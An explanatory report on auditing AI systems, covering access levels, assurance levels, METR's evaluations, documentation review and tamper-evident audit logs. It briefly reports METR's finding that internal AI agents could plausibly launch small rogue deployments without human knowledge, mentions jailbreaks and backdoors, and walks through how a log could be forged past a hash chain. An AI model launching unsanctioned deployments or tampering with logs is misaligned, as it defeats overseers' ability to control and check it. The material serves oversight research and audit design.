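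Auditing a whole organisation costs more than a narrower audit, and there is no agreed way to combine findings about models, committees and data centres into one judgement. Brundage and colleagues call for research on this problem. An organisation-wide audit would also be an indirect way to help the supermarket's applicants, whose question concerns one application. The claim being checked should determine what is audited. A developer's claim that its work as a whole is safe is about the organisation, so an auditor cannot confirm it by testing one model.

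### What each kind of access can settle

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. One example is enough to prove that a failure exists. The auditor can also estimate average behaviour over a defined set of inputs, for instance by submitting 500 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Black-box access cannot show that a failure never occurs, because there are too many possible inputs to test. A form with only 30 yes-or-no questions allows more than a billion combinations of answers, and a language model accepts vastly more inputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that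 a particular input triggers).

Developers can make black-box access more informative without exposing a model's internals. They can switch off the filters around the model or let the auditor read its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. They can also provide a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the public version refuses to help with a cyberattack, the auditor does not know whether it could have helped, and testing the helpful-only version gives a much better idea.

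Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which give the likelihood of each possible next piece of text. Suppose a model gives a particular forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor with log-probabilities can calculate its likelihood directly, but only for wordings they think to check. Charnock and colleagues also class some fine-tuning (here, further training on data the auditor chooses) as grey-box access. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not, which gives a more reliable estimate of the most the model could do.

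With white-box access, the auditor can view and alter all the model's internal states. The auditor can also search systematically for failures by computing gradients, which measure how the output would change if each internal number changed slightly. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which altering internal states exposed harmful behaviour that input-output testing had missed. But a complete view of a network does not prove that it is safe, because researchers can interpret only part of what they see. Like the benefits office's printed decision tree, the weights also contain no record of how anyone used the system.

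Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that black-box tests are hard to generalise from, can mislead, and give little insight into why a system fails. White-box access allows stronger attacks, fine-tuning and closer study of the model's workings. They also called for "outside-the-box" access to material such as documentation, data and code. Stephen Casper also co-wrote the papers by Charnock and by Brundage, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

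The argument is convincing for questions about whether a model lacks a dangerous ability, where a missed failure matters most. But not every audit needs access to a model's internals. The supermarket's auditor could answer the question about interview rates from the hiring records alone.

Documents can settle questions about what a company decided, what data it used and how it tested its model, but they cannot show that the company did what it wrote down. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledges a similar limit in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It says a reviewer of testing methods can find that a test of biological knowledge does not measure the ability to make a weapon, but cannot catch errors that emerge only when someone runs the test. Re-running the test can expose those errors, although developers may withhold the confidential techniques or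 infrastructure needed to repeat it exactly.

The least informative document is an assurance without supporting data. Charnock and colleagues mention one that OpenAI gave to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saying that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could report the assurance but could not see how closely the two sets of results matched.

Interviews with staff can reveal how people make decisions in practice, who felt pressure to approve a release and which documents nobody reads. They help an auditor decide where to look next, but they are weaker as proof because employees may misremember, know only their own part of the work or fear for their jobs. An auditor should check what employees say against records.

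Auditors need enough time to use their access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat those that went wrong.

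### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators access. An evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and could misuse a helpful-only model or leak a list of successful jailbreaks. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Attackers also target evaluators. According to METR's *Updates* page, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

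Auditors can examine a model without taking a copy of it. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the auditor run approved operations through an interface, or have the auditor work on its premises. The developer can also set auditors' accounts to expire automatically and log what each auditor opens. Contracts can impose penalties for leaks. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which "clean teams" study a rival's confidential records but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. They add that a secure test environment should stop the developer from watching the tests, because the developer could otherwise prepare its next model for them.

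These replies are strongest for documents and staff, where other industries have long experience. They are less well tested for white-box access to the largest models. The nonprofit OpenMined has tested a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that uses protected hardware to keep each side's secrets from the other, but only on small models not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that, because companies often volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks. That inference is weak, because a company that volunteers for narrow access has shown only that narrow access suits it. Still, a real security risk justifies controlling how auditors work, though not letting the developer choose which questions they may ask.

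### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much access the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain and made their forecasts of readiness in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Rough cost | Forecast readiness |
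|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Black-box, with chain of thought and removable filters | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously | White-box, for all models | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Weights, training data and deployment settings | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

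At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system and largely accepts the company's statements about everything else. This can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic safeguard failures and obvious gaps between policies and documents, but not undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment or abilities that take sophisticated effort to elicit. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues concede that such work would not count as an audit in some other fields.

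An auditor at AAL-2 gathers direct evidence about the company as well as the system. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments, reads records of decisions and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. These checks can expose sloppiness and selective reporting of favourable results. The auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively lying, so a hidden training run or a sophisticated fraud could escape notice.

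AAL-3 gives the auditor authority to examine any system, process or decision. Automated monitoring continues between inspections, and the auditor accounts for the company's computing power to check for large undisclosed training runs. Several accredited auditors take part, and an oversight body receives their unredacted reports. These measures should detect most concealment, unless the company has compromised the monitoring equipment or several parties collude.

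AAL-4 assumes that the auditee is well resourced and determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from how arms-control treaties are verified, and think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. At this level, several independent teams make unannounced inspections, verify the hardware and offer rewards to whistleblowers. A new method of evasion or a chip tampered with before delivery could still defeat these measures.

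Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The scale helps readers quickly tell a brief test from a long investigation. Its weakness is that each level combines time, access, scope and the auditor's authority, which do not always increase together.

### The access METR has received

In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its work is still some of the clearest public evidence of what developers are willing to show outsiders.

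In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that METR reported on in May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust against efforts to stop them. The report differs from an audit in the strict sense because it estimates risk rather than determining compliance.

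The pilot resembles assurance level AAL-1 in its one-month assessment window and its access to models, but its attention to whole companies is closer to AAL-2. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access made it possible to state the limits of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. For risks from misaligned AI, METR also considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising than assessments of a single model at release.

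METR's independence was more limited than its access. Participants had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR explicitly noted only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then left. METR admits that needing good relations with the companies influenced its decisions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to make such concessions.

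Some later reviewers had much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They could judge whether its reasoning was coherent, but not whether its factual claims were true. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

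Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement for future work, in which a METR team has "employee-like access" and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The team consists of six people with company equipment, office space and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. If the team stays for months and can question staff freely, its access could reach AAL-2 or beyond. It would still fall short of AAL-3 unless METR could insist on examining anything it chose, which ordinary employees cannot do.

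METR's requests concern publication as much as access. It wants regular outside assessment of internal AI use across the industry, with clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. In July 2026 it outlined the questions that outside investigators should answer after an AI agent violates human intent, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. It has also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. Even evaluators with full access can tell the public only what the company lets them publish, and clearer disclosure rules would fix that.

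## Examining the documents

An auditor usually starts with the auditee's documents, because reading them takes less work than testing the system and helps the auditor choose which tests to run. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes information that developers disclose, which the auditor has to take as correct, from experiments the auditor runs on the system. Disclosed information becomes stronger evidence if the auditor can match it to files that somebody created at the time for another purpose.

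### What each document is for

A datasheet describes a dataset, including how the data was collected, whether it relates to people, and whether anyone reviewed the collection on ethical grounds. The name comes from electronics, where a datasheet gives a component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. An auditor of the applicant-ranking program would check whether the people in its training data resemble those it now ranks, and ask who labelled past applications as good or bad, because the program learns to copy those judgements.

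A model card describes a trained model. It should explain how the developers built the model, what they assumed, what they intend it for and how it behaves for different groups of people. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) recommends that auditors use model cards and datasheets together. The auditor compares the model's intended use with its actual use and looks for separate results for each group, since a single accuracy figure can hide a group for which the model often fails.

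A system card describes a whole product, including the filters and tools around the model, though developers use the term loosely and many system cards are mostly about the model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their major models, mainly to report safety tests. The auditor should check which version the developer tested and whether the filters were on.

A risk register lists what could go wrong at each step, preferably with the countermeasure and the person responsible. A team can fill it in using failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from safety engineering in which the team works out how a design could foreseeably fail and plans how to prevent each failure. An auditor looks for risks that nobody tested or that somebody marked as solved without giving a reason. The auditor can also compare the register with customers' complaints, because if customers keep reporting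 a failure that isn't listed, nobody is maintaining the register.

A design history file records how a product was developed. American law requires makers of medical devices to keep one, covering design decisions, reviews, tests and changes. For the ranking program, such a file could show who decided to penalise gaps in employment and which alternatives they rejected. The dates matter because a justification written after the first complaint is poor evidence of what the designers thought beforehand.

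### The technical file under the AI Act

The AI Act will make a file of this kind compulsory for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists nine headings, ranging from the system's purpose and design to its risk management, later changes and monitoring after sale. Several items are especially useful to an auditor. The provider must identify the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones. Where relevant, it must supply datasheets describing the training data's origin, selection, labelling and cleaning. It must also include test logs, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". It must explain why its performance measures suit the system, so the auditor can challenge the choice of measures as well as check the results.

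Providers must write the file before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. Providers must then keep the file available to the authorities for ten years (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 18*).

Annex IV lists topics but gives little idea of how much detail is enough. A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, came out of a pilot scheme with companies and offers more practical advice. It recommends a descriptive sheet for each dataset, version tracking for the data, and a record of the version of any pre-trained model the provider used.

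The guide's main example is an imaginary start-up whose software helps employers decide whom to promote. The start-up names a person responsible for each part of its documentation. When two large customers complain that the software is slow, the start-up rewrites parts of the program and fills in an update sheet. The sheet records the date, the new version, the reason for the update, the changes and every section of the technical file the start-up had to revise. AESIA also wants such sheets to compare test results before and after the change. An auditor could use the sheets to check whether a change meant to make the software faster also altered who gets promoted.

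According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, besides reading the documents, a notified body assessing the system can get full access to the training and test data where relevant, demand more evidence, and run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It may examine the trained model only after other reasonable methods have failed. If the training data breaks the rules, the body must refuse a certificate, and the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. But the makers of most Annex III systems, including hiring software, will assess their own systems instead.

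### The SMACTR procedure

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, combined these documents into a procedure for internal auditors to follow before a product launches. They drew on practices in aerospace, medicine and finance, and called the procedure SMACTR, for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

| Stage | Main documents |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements and statement of principles, from the product team; ethical review and social impact assessment, from the auditors |
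| Mapping | List of the people involved, overview of the system, review of its design history, interview findings, first FMEA |
| Artifact collection | Datasheets and model cards, ideally from the product team; checklist of required documents, from the auditors |
| Testing | Results of attempts to make the system fail; chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Final risk analysis, joint plan for fixing problems, complete design history file, summary report |

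The paper illustrates the stages with two invented clients of a consulting firm. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

During scoping, the auditors ask what the system is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's principles apply. They hardly use the system itself at this stage. The worst outcome for the photo booth seems to be an annoyed customer, while a mistake by the screening tool could leave a child in danger or separate a family.

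In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who made which decisions, interview those people and begin the FMEA. Interviews are necessary because each team's choices may make sense separately but cause a failure when combined. For the booth, the analysis shows that a smile trigger could exclude people with autism and people from cultures with different customs about smiling.

The auditors then collect the documents and note what is missing. The booth's model was trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and the datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in it are 45 or younger. While filling in the model card, the auditors realise that somebody could misuse the model by treating a smile as proof of happiness.

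The auditors concentrate their testing on the risks ranked highest in the FMEA. They give the smile detector images designed to confuse it, and they run the screening tool on varied family profiles to look for bias by race or income. In the story, the booth turns out to work less well for some groups.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare these results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The company might retrain the booth's model on more varied photographs and let customers choose whether to use the smile trigger. It might cancel the screening tool.

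If documents are missing at SMACTR's collection stage, the auditors may make the product team write them retroactively, or may write the documents themselves. This is sensible for improving a product, but it weakens the audit, which then relies partly on evidence created for it, which is what Power complained about. The auditors should at least mark such documents with their true dates. The procedure also takes its criteria from the company's own principles, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these don't specify how close two groups' error rates must be. The paper explains how to carry out such an audit but provides no evidence that it works, since both clients are imaginary.

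Much later work starts from SMACTR. Benbouzid and colleagues call it a major contribution and extend the approach to outside auditors and to every stage of a system's life. *MetaGAI* (2026) describes newer kinds of model cards, including interactive ones that helped users understand a model's behaviour better and linked, machine-readable ones that are easier to trace. Researchers have also proposed an Auditability Card for agents. The AI Act gives documentation legal force and adds signatures and a retention period. According to the German engineering association VDE, a draft European standard, prEN 18285, is meant to list the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements.

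### What happened in two pilots

Benbouzid and colleagues, a group from Volkswagen and several German research institutes, tried their procedure on two real systems. They divided each system's life into formalisation (deciding what the system should do), data management, model management and deployment, and chose which parts to audit. For each of these parts, they looked for documents and a responsible person, then asked questions from a European Commission checklist for trustworthy AI.

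The first system helps engineers calibrate an electrical actuator, a safety component that has to work in different temperatures and on slopes. It ranks possible settings, and an engineer picks one. The auditors could not do a full audit because the product was almost ready for sale and they could no longer get the actual data and all the models from its development. They found that the screen did not show how uncertain the recommendations were. Nobody had recorded which settings the engineers chose, so the company could not tell whether the engineers were simply accepting the top one. The auditors suggested recording the choices, or occasionally shuffling the list to see whether engineers noticed.

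The second system was the vision module of GARMI, a robot that assists elderly people. During rehabilitation exercises, the robot watches the patient's face and stops if it detects pain. The project had undergone a thorough ethical analysis but had not yet produced enough documentation of its data and models to be auditable. The audit mostly resulted in a list of what the team should start recording and a request to show that filming patients complied with data protection law.

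In both cases, missing evidence limited the audit more than any difficulty in interpreting a neural network did. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should check whether a system is auditable before planning the audit, and should start talking to developers early. That is good advice, although two pilots inside one consortium can't show how common these gaps are. The pilots also didn't measure whether the products became safer.

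### The readiness matrix

In a May 2022 white paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the TÜV inspection bodies and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI, Berghoff and colleagues proposed a broader assessment, a "certification readiness matrix" to track which aspects of AI systems auditors can audit. Its rows cover the phases of a system's life and the system's surroundings, and its columns cover security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability, traceability and risk management. Each cell gets a score from 0 (not auditable) to 10 (fully auditable).

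Traceability and risk management scored highest, followed by some parts of performance, because auditors could largely adapt older methods to them. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability scored lowest. The scores deserve little weight because they came from the authors' intuition about ten workshop talks. Each cell shows the best result from any talk, so the matrix describes what was possible in principle in 2021 rather than what companies usually achieved. It also leaves out bias, privacy and human oversight.

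The ranking is still plausible and somewhat worrying. Auditors were best at checking whether a company had kept records and managed its risks, and worst at checking whether the system would withstand an attack or an unfamiliar situation. Auditors who use only the methods that work best will therefore learn more about the company's paperwork than about the system itself.

### How complete published documentation is

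Good methods for checking documents only help if the documents exist. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models on Hugging Face had a model card. The median card had about 238 words, barely enough to describe one test properly.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads each. They used software to compile the available information on each model into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into the model. The software found a licence for 73% of the models, named datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. Developers who documented one thing tended to document others. Among models with both a linked research paper and named datasets, 49% listed limitations, compared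 with 7% of models with neither.

These figures probably understate what the cards contain. The software found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, yet *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. The software may have missed information that people wrote in ordinary prose. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which assessed 100 cards, reports much higher rates. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, roughly 60% described uses for which the model was unsuitable, and about 20% covered interpretability.

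The true rates are uncertain, but developers fairly consistently describe what a model is more often than where it fails. These counts cover public models on one platform, many from small publishers, so they can't be used to judge the largest developers' system cards. They also measure only whether a statement exists. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what independent users got. To find such a gap, an auditor has to trace a claim back to its evidence.

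### Tracing one claim to its evidence

Suppose the model card for version 2.3 of the applicant-ranking program contains this claim: "The program agrees with experienced recruiters on 91% of cashier applications, and the rates for men and women differ by less than two percentage points." The auditor could trace it as follows.

1. The test report. The card refers to a report from 3 March, signed by the head of testing, which identifies the model, test set and script.
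2. The model. The report includes a fingerprint of the model file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters them. It matches the file that the supermarket uses.
3. The dataset version. The company tested the program on version 4 of its cashier test set, which has 4,000 past applications, half of them from women. The auditor reads the datasheet to see who labelled them and checks that none were also in the training data.
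4. The evaluation script. The auditor reads the code to see what it counts as agreement and whether it skips incomplete applications.
5. The result file. It has one row per application. The auditor counts agreement on 1,836 of the 2,000 men (91.8%) and 1,804 of the 2,000 women (90.2%), which gives 91.0% overall and a gap of 1.6 points.

The auditor then runs the script again and gets the same numbers, so the claim is correct for this test. The claim is less certain for future applicants. If these 4,000 are a random sample of those applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about -0.2 to 3.4 points. The recruiters may also have been biased, in which case agreeing with them does not prove fairness.

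A dishonest company could fabricate the whole set of files. Fingerprints of the files make this harder if the company gives them to an outsider at the time of the test. Erfan and colleagues mention a tool that signs a bill of materials, including fingerprints, during training. But a fingerprint can show only that a file hasn't changed, not that the test was well designed.

The trace breaks at the third step if the report mentions only "the cashier test set" and the company has kept versions 3 and 4 of it. The auditor can run the program on both. If both runs support the claim, the claim is sound and only the record-keeping is at fault. If the program agrees with the recruiters on 91% of version 4 but only 86% of version 3, nobody can tell whether the published figure honestly reported the test. The auditor should call that question undecidable and report both results. A missing model version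 is worse, because the figure might describe a program that the supermarket never bought. Annex IV requires the system's version, so the file could fail that requirement even if the accuracy claim remains undecided.

A changed test set calls for more suspicion. Suppose the result file has only 3,700 rows, and an older file shows agreement on 3,480 of the original 4,000 applications, or 87%. Somebody removed 300 applications before the final count, and the program had disagreed with the recruiters on 187 of them. The new figure is 3,367 out of 3,700, which is exactly 91%. The removals could have an innocent explanation, such as duplicates or unreadable files. The auditor should look for a removal rule written before its author saw the results, and check that it was applied to all 4,000 applications. Without such a rule, the auditor should report 87% as the result on the original set, treat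 the 91% claim as unsupported, and examine more of the company's other claims than originally planned. This evidence alone doesn't prove intent to deceive.

In another case, every file matches and the auditor can reproduce the 91%, but nobody signed the report and no one at the company knows who approved it. The accuracy claim still stands because it doesn't depend on a signature. The auditor should record a separate failure of accountability, because no one can explain why the company chose these applications or decided that 91% was good enough, or be held responsible if those decisions were wrong. The company should appoint an owner for future tests. If a manager offers to sign the March report now, the auditor should accept the signature only with today's date, since a late signature can't show that anyone reviewed the results before the program went on sale.

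## Keeping logs that an auditor can use

To investigate a complaint about a particular decision, an auditor needs logs as well as documents.

Suppose a woman applies for a cashier's job at a supermarket in May, the ranking program rejects her, and she complains in September. By then the software company has released a new version and the supermarket has changed its settings. The auditor has to find out which version ranked her, what information it received, what score it gave her, what score she needed and whether a manager looked at the result. Running the program again helps only if somebody has kept the old model file, the settings and her exact application. If the program uses a language model that picks its words partly at random, it may give a different answer even then, so the log has to contain the original output.

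*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar case at an imaginary bank. A customer follows a chatbot's advice and later learns that the mortgage it recommended was unsuitable. The bank needs to know which model, prompt and settings were live at the time and who had approved them, but many organisations scatter this information across training tools, configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes an audit trail, a single chronological log of technical events and human decisions that makes later tampering detectable.

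### What to log over a model's life

The developer should start the log with the data, recording each dataset's version, source, licence and filtering. The entry for each training run links that dataset version to the version of the code, the hyperparameters and a fingerprint of the resulting model file. If an auditor finds that the program marks people down for gaps in employment, the auditor can follow these links back to the applications it learned from.

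Many companies start from somebody else's model. Ojewale and colleagues want them to record its exact version, how they obtained it, its licence restrictions and its intended use. Companies also often adapt a model without retraining it, by changing the prompt, the documents it can search or the filters around it. These need version numbers too, because a reworded prompt can change who gets an interview even though the model file stays the same.

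The same log should have an entry for each approval, naming the person who approved the version, the use they approved it for, the test results they relied on and any conditions they set. If somebody waives a normal safeguard, the entry should state the reason and when the waiver ends. A deployment entry records when and where the version went live, for which users and with which settings, and who could change those settings or restore an earlier version.

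Once the system is in use, the log records its inputs and outputs and what people did with them. Companies easily overlook what people did. In the Volkswagen group's pilot audit of a calibration tool, nobody had recorded which of the recommended settings the engineers chose. The log should also include monitoring alerts and the response to each one, so that an auditor can tell whether staff ignored an alert or never received one. For AI agents, it also needs to include tool calls and delegated tasks.

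The entry below uses the core fields that Ojewale and colleagues propose, with invented values for the rejected application.

| Field | Value | Use to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | 88213 | Lets other records refer to this entry |
| timestamp | 2026-05-14T10:32:07Z | Places the decision before or after each change of version or settings |
| system | cashier-hiring | Identifies the software that produced the entry |
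| actor | ranking-service | Identifies who or what acted; for an override, this would be the manager |
| event_type | InferenceResponseMetadata | Marks the entry as an output of the model |
| model_id | ranker-2.3 | Leads to the tests and approval of this version |
| dataset_id | cashier-training-6 | Leads to the data behind this version |
| deployment_id | supermarket-2 | Leads to the settings in force and the people who could change them |
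| details | Score 66, cut-off 70, rejected; fingerprint and location of the application | Gives the outcome and a way to find and check the input |
| prev_hash | 9c07 | Links the entry to the one before |
| curr_hash | d25a | Shows later changes to this entry |
| sig (optional) | Signature of the ranking service | Shows whose key signed the entry |

The entry does not explain why the program gave her 66. But an earlier entry shows that the supermarket's hiring director approved a cut-off of 60, which she would have passed, so the auditor can look for whoever raised it.

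### The design by Ojewale and colleagues

Small pieces of software called emitters do most of the recording. A developer attaches them to tools already in use, and each emitter writes an entry when something happens. An emitter in the training software records events such as FineTuneStart, Evaluation and CheckpointSaved. Some emitters record deployments and changes of settings, while others record live events such as GuardrailTriggered (a filter was activated) or DriftDetected (the data or the model's behaviour has shifted).

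Emitters can't capture why a manager approved a release, so people write those entries themselves. The design has three types of these entries: an Approval, a RiskWaiver for an exception to the usual controls, and an Attestation, in which somebody vouches for a fact such as a dataset's licence. Each records the person's name, their reasons and what the decision covers.

All the entries go into one store, where they can be added but not changed or deleted. Companies that work together don't have to share their raw logs. The software company can give the supermarket a signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with the model's version and fingerprint. The supermarket's auditor can then confirm that both companies mean the same model without seeing the training data. Until someone opens the underlying entry, the auditor has to trust the software company about what it contains.

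The auditor's interface checks that the log is intact, filters it by model or deployment to produce a timeline, and compares versions. It can also export selected entries and log the export, so that there is a record of who looked at what. An industry can add its own rules, such as requiring approval before every deployment, and software could then flag any deployment that lacked prior approval.

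Ojewale and colleagues built part of this as a free Python library. A developer can connect it to a popular training tool with a few lines of code, and a compliance officer can record an approval without touching the program. The library is evidence that the design is feasible. They describe the extra effort as modest but report no measurements of it. They leave to future research how auditors use such logs and whether keeping them changes anyone's behaviour.

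They also acknowledge that a log gives the order of events without proving that one caused another. This hardly matters for the rejected applicant, because the score of 66 lies between the old cut-off and the new one. But if the share of women invited to interview fell in the month after an update, the auditor would need tests to find out whether the update caused the fall. A busy system can also produce millions of entries, too many for anyone to read without software to summarise them.

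### What developers log now

Continuous auditing means checking a system repeatedly as it runs instead of once a year, so it depends on logs that already contain the right measurements. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied what developers log. They picked 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used at least one of 20 software libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability or security. They found 2,937 relevant logging statements in the code, and two researchers classified what each statement in a sample of 340 recorded.

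Of these statements, 14% recorded hyperparameters, 5% recorded performance measures such as accuracy, and 4% recorded model weights. Another 73% recorded no metric and were mostly used for debugging. The researchers could not classify the remaining 3%. None of the classified statements recorded measures of fairness, explainability or privacy, even though the projects had the software to calculate them. In one credit-risk project, the developers had calculated fairness measures but saved them in a separate file.

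The 73% figure is less damning than it looks, because an entry without a metric can still be useful to an auditor, such as one recording that a manager approved version 2.3. Public code also reveals little about what a company logs once a system is in use. The absence of fairness measures is more significant, because Foalem and colleagues chose projects whose developers were already interested in such matters. Typical projects probably log even less about them.

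They then drew up a list of measurements to log and sent a survey to 2,735 contributors to the projects, of whom 22 replied. All but one agreed that logging for fairness is vital to an audit. When asked which measurements they considered, documented or logged, 20 chose standard ones such as accuracy, and nobody chose individual fairness, meaning that a model treats similar people alike. Because the replies were so few and came mostly from researchers, the survey can only suggest that developers approve of such logging more often than they do it.

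To follow the list, the company would log measures such as the selection rates of men and women each time it retrains the ranking program's model. An auditor could then see a gap widening over several versions. To settle the complaint about 14 May, the auditor would also need entries about individual decisions.

### How to seal a log

A company that wants to hide something can edit its log. The simplest defence is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones, at least until a set date. This stops accidental changes and casual tampering, but it proves little to an outsider, because an administrator may be able to switch off the restriction or copy an edited log into a new store. The auditor has to check who can do either.

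A hash chain makes edits visible. It relies on the same kind of fingerprint that identifies a model file, which a hash function calculates. Nobody has found a practical way to write a second text with the same fingerprint as the first. Ojewale and colleagues use a standard function, SHA-256, whose fingerprints are usually written as 64 characters. Their software calculates each entry's fingerprint from its contents and the fingerprint of the entry before. Here is a chain of three entries, with made-up fingerprints of four characters:

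| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 March: the hiring director approves version 2.3 with a cut-off of 60 | GENESIS (a fixed starting word) | 4b1e |
| 2 | 12 May: a regional manager raises the cut-off to 70 | 4b1e | 9c07 |
| 3 | 14 May: the program gives the application 66 and rejects it | 9c07 | d25a |

The regional manager had no authority to raise the cut-off. After the complaint, somebody at the supermarket changes "a regional manager" in entry 2 to "the hiring director". The auditor is less likely to notice the change if the forger is thorough.

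1. The forger changes only the words. The auditor recalculates the fingerprint of entry 2 and gets 31fa, which does not match the stored 9c07.
2. The forger also replaces 9c07 with 31fa in entry 2. Entry 3 still gives 9c07 as the previous fingerprint, so the link between the two entries is broken.
3. The forger also copies 31fa into entry 3 and recalculates that entry's fingerprint, which becomes 7e60. Every link now matches, and an auditor who has only this file cannot detect the change.

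A hash chain therefore shows only that the entries are consistent with one another. To show that nobody has rewritten them, the auditor needs a copy of the last fingerprint, d25a, from somewhere the forger could not reach. The auditor also needs this copy to detect deletions at the end, because if the forger removes entry 3, the first two still form a valid chain. Replaying the chain can't reveal that the latest entries are missing unless the auditor knows from another source where it should end, so Ojewale and colleagues overstate what replaying does when they write that it confirms nobody has truncated the log.

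Digital signatures tie entries to whoever wrote them. The writer signs each fingerprint with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If the software company's server signs the entries and the supermarket does not have the private key, the forger can still calculate 31fa and 7e60 but cannot sign them. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this entry, but not when. Signatures offer no protection if the forger has the key, as a company does when it signs its own log. Deleting entry 3 would also leave the signatures on the other two entries valid.

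An outside timestamp supplies the missing date. On the evening of 14 May, the logging software sends d25a to an independent service, which adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. The service never receives the log. Because d25a depends on all three entries, the timestamp proves that the original chain existed by that evening. The forged chain ends in 7e60, which has no timestamp from May.

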